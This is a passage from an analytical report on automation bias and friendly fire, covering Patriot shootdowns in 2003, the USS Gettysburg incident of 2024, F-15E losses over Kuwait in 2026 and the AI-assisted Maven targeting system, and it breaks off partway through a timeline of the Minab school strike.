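In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles leave too little time for an operator to work through each step. But he thinks the Army was too pleased with the system after the war and began to rely on automatic mode without good reason. According to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance had made it the default by 2002.

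The Army's confidence rested partly on a mistake. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* describes how a battery in 1991 fired two Patriots in what seemed to be the first wartime interception of a ballistic missile, although there was no incoming missile. The Patriots appeared to manoeuvre and hit something, so people who saw the launch had reason to count a false alarm as a success.

### The Tornado

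The fullest public account of the first loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. At 02:48 local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), received no reply and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

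The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the transponder successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked its switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but the crew could not follow it because they did not know about the fault.

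The battery's IFF equipment could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor. They would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, which is doubtful if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The operators learned little from the missing IFF reply, because the software had already used it in classifying the track as a missile. They needed information from outside the battery, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

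Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board gives about one minute, and adds that the software would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. The crew might have had time for a call through the relay in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from the track's first appearance and the time from its classification. The board's figure is the better guide to the whole episode because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing ballistic missiles.

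According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US inquiry concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF board agreed that they had complied with the rules but listed those rules among the causes. It also criticised the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave little attention to identifying false alarms.

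The launch was a commission error, because the crew acted on a wrong classification. It is less clear whether it was also automation bias, because they looked for further evidence, though the check they used could not expose the mistake. Waiting would have saved the Tornado, but if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the delay could have allowed it to destroy their radar or kill them.

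### The F-16 that fired back

Two days later, according to SpaceNews, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. In an account in the AI Incident Database, the pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at the battery. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that he hit a radar. Nobody died. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with the battery, recalled that the soldiers first thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

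The pilot was correctly warned that a radar had locked on to him, but he was wrong about whose it was. He had reason to hurry, because an enemy battery might have been about to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had faced a similar choice. A missile appeared to be approaching, and the crew had no quick way to establish who had fired it.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a carrier-based F/A-18 pilot, near Karbala. More than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq each day. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns.

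Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The batteries could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each track before a launch. In effect, they improvised consent control in a system still set to veto control.

On 2 April, the system indicated a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Not knowing the mode would be mode confusion, like the McCain officer's mistaken belief about her steering system. Forgetting that a ready launcher would fire in that mode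 would be a lapse of memory, which a larger mode label on his screen might not have prevented.

The standby arrangement made either mistake more likely because making a launcher ready, a routine preparation, now also gave permission to fire. Commanders had introduced the arrangement to prevent another wrongful launch, but it left no step between preparing to fire and firing.

Sources differ on what the system had detected. According to Hawley's 2017 account, interference between radars had created a false missile track. The Patriot flew towards it, switched on its seeker near the expected target and found White's jet instead. A Washington Post article reprinted by the AI Incident Database says the military inquiry concluded that Patriot operators had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Hawley's 2007 report also describes the F/A-18 as misclassified.

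Some evidence supports the false track. Riggs said that operators had been seeing spurious ballistic missiles on their screens. He also reported for CBS-11 News (2004) that both lost aircraft had appeared as ballistic missiles, but the RAF board, which had better access to the evidence, found otherwise for the Tornado. Hawley's later version may be a correction, since he had worked with the inquiry documents, but he does not explain the change.

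The two versions imply different remedies. If the software misclassified White's jet, better classification or a working IFF exchange might have saved him. If it was tracking something that did not exist, IFF could not have exposed the error, because nothing was there to reply. The jet might even have appeared elsewhere on the screen, correctly labelled as friendly. The operators' remaining chance would have been to recognise the false track and stop the launch or abort the missile.

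An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the missile after launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the reprimand was unwarranted. The public sources do not describe that evidence or how many seconds he had to act, so it is hard to tell who was right.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This almost certainly reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request approval. Patriot fired no more missiles in that phase of the war. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence.

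### How bad was the record?

Hawley reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. This alarming friendly-fire rate led the Army to ask Hawley's team for a study, but it comes from very few events. If the engagements are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

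The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the losses with the volume of friendly air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot units were operating, so Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two losses amount to one for every 20,500 sorties. That is the risk to a pilot on a single flight, while the 18% is the share of Patriot launches aimed at the wrong target. Because friendly sorties outnumbered missile engagements by more than 4,000 to one, even a very small error rate could produce both figures, for the reason given in the earlier calculation about false alarms.

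The board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements were successes and one was a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

The Defense Science Board task force on Patriot blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three shortcomings, though it warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, Navy ships and radar aircraft did not share tracks well enough to form a reliable common picture. Patriot's largely automatic procedures were also better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

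For this last problem, the board recommended giving operators more control. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more control without much added delay. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, feared that the incidents would lead to changes that slowed future operations.

More control would probably have helped in the F/A-18 case, since a separate approval step would have kept the director's order from launching a missile. It is less clear that more control would have saved the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. They do not specify which incidents, but if Hawley is right that the F/A-18 battery was in automatic mode, they can only mean the Tornado. In that case, the Patriot crew already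 had consent control but lacked information that could have given them a reason to refuse.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

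A team that studied the friendly-fire losses traced them to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this knowledge did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army taught crews to trust the system without question and drilled them in routines. It also tended to put inexperienced people in the most important positions. The team concluded that crews had relied on the automation far more than its record justified, and that they had mostly done what the Army trained them to do.

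From this, Hawley drew his best-known claim, that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Such a crew can still act, as the tactical director did on 2 April, but he did not understand the consequences well enough for his action to serve as control. The Army officially required "positive human control" of these weapons, but Hawley thought that in practice it often settled for having somebody in the seat.

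The claim is persuasive as a warning but difficult to test, because nobody has defined how much training is adequate. The RAF board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but criticised the content of their training. Hawley himself writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work. The claim becomes true by definition if the only evidence of too little training is that the crew failed to catch an error.

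Hawley's evidence has other limits. His team studied two losses after the fact, without a comparison group of crews with different training. In the other nine engagements, crews from the same organisation, with the same habit of trusting the machine, were right to fire at the missiles. Hawley had also opposed the use of automatic mode for years, so he was not a neutral investigator.

However, Hawley had made the argument before the losses, in a 1992 paper warning the Army about the course it was taking with automatic mode. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. This is Hawley's own anecdote, and the paper was unpublished at the time, but it makes his account harder to dismiss as hindsight.

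### Training as a remedy

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, distinguish two levels of skill. Routine expertise is the ability to run an engagement properly when everything works. To improve it, they wanted the Army to analyse what the job required, write better scenarios, set clear performance standards, allow enough time, use qualified instructors and give trainees proper feedback. Adaptive expertise, which builds on routine expertise, is the ability to cope when the automation is wrong or the situation is unfamiliar. For example, if a track did not answer an IFF query, a crew with only routine expertise might fire, while a crew with adaptive expertise might ask whether the software had already taken the missing answer into account.

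To develop these skills, Hawley favoured deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on difficult cases and receive feedback. His article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a demonstration course that his team and the air defence school built with new equipment, lesson modules and experienced operators as instructors. They tried it with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. He calls the results positive but gives no figures. The Army then let units buy the equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which he considered the most important part.

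The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which required operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This gave commanders the control they had wanted from standby, without turning an order to prepare into an order to fire. The Army also tried out a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, because two people in a van could no longer handle engagements alone.

In the mid-2000s, the Army ran an operational test of a new command post and new Patriot software written to correct many of the faults of 2003. Simulated friendly-fire losses, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley's 2007 report. But he had also warned that the soldiers in the test were poorly prepared. The test therefore showed that the equipment and crews together were still unsafe, but not whether the new design would have worked with better-prepared crews.

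Army evaluators concluded after this test that operators needed more skill to use the new software than the Army's standard training provided. In 2011, Hawley quoted the Pentagon's chief tester, who had reached the same conclusion after a later test. The Army's personnel system was part of the problem, because operators need several years of full-time work to become competent and the system kept moving them to other jobs.

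By 2017, Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators how to question a classification. But it had not made the training much longer. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not practised.

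There is good evidence that the Army's training was inadequate, but not that better training would have prevented the losses. One reason for doubt is Hawley's own view that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still thinks training is worth improving, and that high automation is necessary against a large missile attack, in which a crew that distrusts the system could be overwhelmed. Some other measures would have relied less on the missile crew. After the Tornado loss, for example, the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

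### Is the comparison with Aegis fair?

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to argue that organisations can create or reduce automation bias. They consider the two systems very similar and attribute much of the difference in how people use them to Army and Navy policy. They match the main functions as follows:

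| Function | Patriot | Aegis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic identification | One mode assigns identities to tracks | Separate settings query IFF, assign identities and remove false tracks |
| Firing under consent control | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Firing under veto control | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special", for threats that meet set parameters |

The Army made automatic engagement the default and taught crews to trust it. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying a track, even when the system could identify it automatically, and its training materials stressed the sailors' responsibility for the result. This is reasonable evidence that the two services had different attitudes to automation.

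Patriot crews and ships' crews had different jobs. In 2003, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its crews were there to stop ballistic missiles, which left them very little time to respond, and could otherwise fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. That mission gave the Army a better reason to prefer automatic fire than a ship's crew has when its main task is to identify aircraft. The Army's mistake was to keep that preference in crowded airspace, with crews who often lacked information that other units had.

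The equipment also differed. As the table shows, an Aegis crew could automate some parts of identification and leave others to people, whereas Hawley criticised Patriot's automatic mode as all-or-nothing. The Navy's apparent caution may therefore be partly due to a design that made caution easier.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 1991 Navy training manual as evidence of scepticism, because it warns that IFF equipment may be faulty. But the same passage tells crews that they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct IFF response. A Navy crew that followed this advice could have made the same mistake about the Tornado.

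Their main evidence that the Navy's approach has its own dangers is the Vincennes. They believe its crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, but Aegis never made one. The case shows that a larger human role can end in disaster, but it is poor evidence that the Navy had taught its crews to distrust the machine. Hawley draws the opposite lesson, listing the Vincennes among the earlier accidents that should have warned Patriot's developers about their system.

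A fair comparison of safety would require data on how many aircraft each system tracked, how often its crews fired and how difficult the identifications were. Kahn and colleagues do not have those data, and a few accidents fifteen years apart cannot replace them. The Army nevertheless borrowed from the Navy when it designed its Fire Coordination Center, which Hawley compares to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. The extra people can help if they bring in information that the operators in the van do not have, but the combat information center on the Vincennes did not keep a false report from reaching the captain.

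## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet seconds after its two crew ejected. The second missed another jet by one or two aircraft lengths. The cruiser's crew had identified both jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship's own IFF equipment was faulty, and the people on watch did not know it. When a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in 2003, it was probably the aircraft's IFF transponder that was broken.

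The Navy released its command investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the findings in one sentence, which attributes the incident to insufficient joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The investigation is 152 pages long and heavily redacted, and most of the public detail comes from journalists who quoted it.

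### The night of 21–22 December

The Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the Truman's strike group (the carrier and the warships and aircraft operating with it). According to American Homefront Project (2025), the ship had the latest version of Aegis, the combat system the Vincennes carried in 1988. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The Truman had been in the Red Sea for about a week, and the Gettysburg had joined it only three days earlier.

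On the evening of 21 December, the strike group carried out its first attack on Houthi targets. The Gettysburg had taken no part in the planning. Marine Corps Times reports that the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's defence briefing, and that some units never received it. The jets took off at about 17:00 UTC. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, so the strike group reassigned some of the jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators this had surprised him. He called his superiors that night to voice his concern.

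As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. They also seem to have been unsure whether the Houthi attack was over, according to Business Insider. Anyone in that position would have had few innocent explanations for a fast contact approaching the carrier.

At 23:25 UTC, or 2:25 a.m. local time, the Gettysburg fired at a Super Hornet serving as a tanker. The jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected. A second Super Hornet, which had just taken fuel from the first, was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and another launch, and the pilot used his afterburners to try to outrun the missile.

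The jet's crew described the second missile as a near miss. They saw its motor burn out, felt their jet shake as it passed, and watched it hit the sea. The Washington Times (2025) writes that the missile "deactivated before impact", which could suggest instead that someone on the cruiser had aborted it. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

### How the picture degraded

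The cruiser normally had several ways to recognise a returning jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation at length on what was wrong with them, and Marine Corps Times gives the times of the main data-link outage.

| Source of information | Normal contribution | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF | Shows a friendly aircraft's coded reply | Several kinds of intermittent failure |
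| Link 16 data link | Shares tracks, and each aircraft's own report of its position and identity | Frequent losses, including one from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 UTC |
| The cruiser's main radar | Measures position and movement | Reduced coverage during a helicopter landing, until shortly before the launches |
| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft | Provides a second view from the air | Radar problems |

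Operators told investigators about several IFF faults. Some replies were "stale", presumably meaning that an old reply stayed on the screen after the aircraft had moved on. Sometimes the display did not show Mode 5, the encrypted mode that replaced the Mode 4 used by Patriot batteries in 2003. Replies also failed to correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that merges radar data from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. When that happened, the ship could receive a valid friendly reply without attaching it to the right track.

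These faults were hard to test for because they were intermittent. An operator can check IFF by looking for a reply from an aircraft known to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter. If the reply appears, the equipment is working at that moment, but the fault could return a minute later.

The long Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the shooting, so it cannot by itself explain why the jets had no friendly label. The investigators also listed a separate problem with the messages each aircraft sends to report its position and identity. A crew that saw the link return might reasonably have assumed these messages had resumed too.

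The reduced radar coverage may have affected tracking even after the helicopter landed. When a radar loses an aircraft and finds it again, the software may open a new track without the identity that operators had given the old one. This could explain why the jets lost their friendly labels, but there is no public evidence that it happened.

### What the watch team did not know

The watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times, the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. TWZ reported that nobody had properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

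Others in the Navy did know about the problems. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system the cruiser used to exchange data with other units. This affected identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. Marine Corps Times describes weeks of IFF failures that the strike group had left essentially unaddressed.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites a claim that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. With six-hour watches, that would mean two or three failures per watch, and it is hard to see how operators could have believed the equipment was sound. Perhaps most of the failures were brief or looked like ordinary gaps in the data. The figure needs confirmation because it is second-hand and the same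 article mistakes UTC times for local ones.

The watch team's difficulty can be called unknown sensor health. A supervisor sees no friendly reply and cannot tell whether the aircraft has failed to answer or the ship has failed to show the answer. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that nine friendly jets approach the carrier for every enemy missile, that missiles never answer IFF, and that working equipment shows a reply from 98% of friendly jets. When the equipment is down, it shows no replies at all. The probability that a silent contact is a missile is then

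P(missile | silence) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × s),

where s is the chance that a friendly jet shows no reply. If the equipment is certainly working, s is 0.02. If there is a 10% chance that it is down, s rises to 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.118.

| Chance that IFF is down | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 85% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even a 10% chance of a fault makes silence much weaker evidence. A new watch team that does not know about recent failures will therefore be far too confident, even if it reasons correctly from what is on the screen. In November 1979, by contrast, the officers who rejected the false missile warning knew that their sensors were working.

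However, telling the operators about the fault might not have been enough. The example assumes they knew that friendly jets were still in the air. If they thought most had landed and put the chance of a missile at 90% before looking at IFF, their estimate would stay at 90% after they learned that IFF was down. This limits how much a sensor-status display could have helped the Gettysburg's crew, who also needed to know how many jets were still flying.

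### Whether anyone misread a display

The two jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". If the new operators read that label, they read it correctly, but on this account they wrongly assumed that a friendly aircraft would have been labeled "friendly".

The public accounts don't explain how the contact went from "unknown" to "missile". An operator may have inferred a missile from the contact's speed and heading. Or the software may have suggested a missile and the crew accepted it, which would be a commission error. The first case would call for better evidence or training, while the second might call for changes to the classification software.

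Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators blamed people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This fits automation bias, but it does not show which output they wrongly trusted. The shooting still counts as an error of redirection in this report's sense, because the crew misjudged how far to believe what they saw.

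It is also hard to say how much trust would have been appropriate. The operators had no warning of the fault, so they had less reason for doubt than the second officer of the Royal Majesty, whose lookouts kept reporting sightings that did not fit his map. The officers who knew about weeks of failures and did not pass this on are easier to criticise.

### Correct information that did not reach the decision

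The Washington Times quotes the investigators as saying that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes a broader finding that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

The Truman was conducting flight operations and preparing to land the jets, so it must have had some of that information. Someone on the Gettysburg could have asked the carrier how many aircraft were still in the air. The answer would have corrected the belief that they had all landed, without relying on IFF, Link 16 or radar. But the two ships communicated poorly. They gave aircrews conflicting information, and there was confusion about what the cruiser was firing at.

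At 23:25, according to Marine Corps Times, the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, on a contact that others had identified as an anti-ship missile. So at least one display in the strike group contained evidence of the mistake before someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

### Almost five minutes without an order

For almost five minutes after the first report at 23:25, the battle watch captain, the officer running the strike group's watch, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but according to Marine Corps Times, commanders saw the danger too late to avert the disaster by using it.

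That is probably true of the first jet, but the second launch came about a minute later. To prevent it, the battle watch captain would have had to recognise the mistake and give an order almost at once, and the cruiser's crew would have had to hear and obey it. The investigators thought the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. The remaining four minutes did not affect the two jets the cruiser had fired at, but they left the third at risk.

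An earlier order might also have failed to get through. TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. It is unclear who made these calls, but they may have come from the aircrews, since the second crew sent several mayday calls as the missile approached.

The strike group's staff had a form of veto control over the Gettysburg. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain now at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that superior officers are obliged to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. But while the staff tried to work out what was happening, the cruiser remained free to fire. If any credible report of friendly fire had triggered an immediate hold, the staff would not have needed to understand the situation before stopping the cruiser. Holding all fire would have been dangerous if Houthi missiles had still been on their way, so the hold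 might have to cover only the contacts in question.

### The captain and the system

The investigators judged that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They found that he had low situational awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and that his team could not help him regain it. They added that earlier actions and decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

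There is a reasonable case for holding the captain responsible. The investigators thought he could have understood and mitigated both the faulty equipment and the weaknesses of his crew. He had also called his superiors about a change to the plan for the jets that night, so he had reason to check which aircraft were still flying. But the heavily redacted report does not show which facts reached him just before he fired. Others on the ship or in the strike group may have had information that never reached him but that a better-organised team would have passed on.

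His ship had also had little practice with the strike group it was protecting. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the group. An official in the group told investigators that he would have liked a joint training voyage of more than two days, so the crews could try something, see it fail and try something else. Business Insider reported that fatigue may also have played a part.

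Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame when he signed off on the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up from the state of the strike group's equipment and its proficiency. Senior officers have less reason for bias when admitting their own failures than when blaming subordinates, so his statement is good evidence for a wider cause.

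Some of the software defects were also beyond any one captain's control. A Navy official told reporters that the problem with how IFF worked alongside other systems existed across the fleet. More than 30 surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting. Business Insider describes only one other friendly-fire incident in the Red Sea, in February 2024, when a German warship fired at an American drone and missed because of a radar malfunction. If the IFF defect was as widespread as the official said, it was not enough by itself to make a crew shoot down a friendly jet.

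The captain may have been what distinguished the Gettysburg, but it could also have been the change of watch, the long separation from the carrier or bad luck. One shootdown is too little evidence to separate these causes. The system causes still seem more important for preventing another, because a more careful captain would have inherited the same unreported faults and the same poorly integrated team. He might have asked one more question before firing, which is a good reason to train captains to do so, but that training would not be a dependable safeguard.

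The Navy replaced Hodges about six weeks after the incident. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not say whether the Navy fired him for cause. Officials said they had taken "accountability actions" but refused to describe the results.

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis defects. Business Insider puts the price of the lost jet at about $60 million. Officials also announced 15 training initiatives, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfare Development Center. The corrections and training address causes that the investigators identified, but spending and the number of initiatives are poor measures of safety. Better measures would be how often IFF now fails to attach a reply to the right track, and how often crews in realistic exercises notice the failure. The official who described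 the software work said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog of defects.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Fifteen months after the Gettysburg shooting, US forces lost three more jets to friendly fire. The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran had responded by launching missiles and drones at countries across the Gulf. At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

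US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during active combat, that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, and that the cause was under investigation (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). In September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

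Press reports soon pointed to a fighter rather than the ground-based missile battery that the phrase "air defences" had suggested. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the incident who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Central Command declined to comment. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). The Journal relied on three unnamed sources who knew of the early findings, and Reuters could not independently verify its report, according to Zougla.gr's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*.

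Kuwaiti forces had reason to be tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait the day before. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* lists what investigators were checking, including whether the identification systems worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the American flight routes and whether the two sides could communicate. Radar signals and jamming might also have disrupted military communications.

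Each possibility implies a different kind of error. If the F-15Es' transponders were off or broken, the Kuwaiti pilot could have queried them properly and received no answer. If he never queried them, the equipment was not to blame. He might also have acted on a false identification from a radar operator on the ground, so that the important mistake happened before he saw the jets. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested the jets were hit by small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. He also said that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by eye, and that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. If the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to see what he was shooting at, the error may have had little to do with an automated display.

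## AI targeting support in the 2026 Iran war

Two days before the F-15Es went down over Kuwait, a US cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base, and the US target record still described it as military. That mistake had been in a database for years, and several people had a chance to find it before the war began, whereas the Gettysburg's crew had to interpret a contact that was already approaching. Later that spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot.

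### What Maven shows and which steps it shortens

The Maven Smart System is a targeting platform that Palantir, a data-analytics company, built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). It also classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning a strike by clicking and dragging within one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The software can suggest targets and help staff compare ways of attacking them, including the fuel and munitions required.

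Journalists disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which works inside Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti mentions only that it scans and summarises documents, and Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* states that it does not directly create targets. A planner can check a summary against the original document, but errors in a ranking are harder to spot.

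Under US doctrine, a commander still decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. This arrangement is consent control, but the commander's consent comes at the end of a long process.

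For a fixed site such as a naval base, the process starts years earlier. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the base at Minab would have been on a target list compiled by the US over decades and examined by military lawyers. Reviewers would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looked odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. An optional step called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war but that it is unclear whether it vetted them.

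Maven therefore mainly sped up the work between the existing target list and the launch. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. The review did not have to be as hurried as that rate suggests, because many people could work in parallel and much of the list already existed. Checking 1,000 fixed sites at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. A large headquarters could manage this, but only if its commanders assigned the people and allowed the time.

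### A school in a military record

The table combines satellite analysis by The Washington Post (2026) with reports on the intelligence records from The Decoder and The New Arab (*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school building and the base in one compound |
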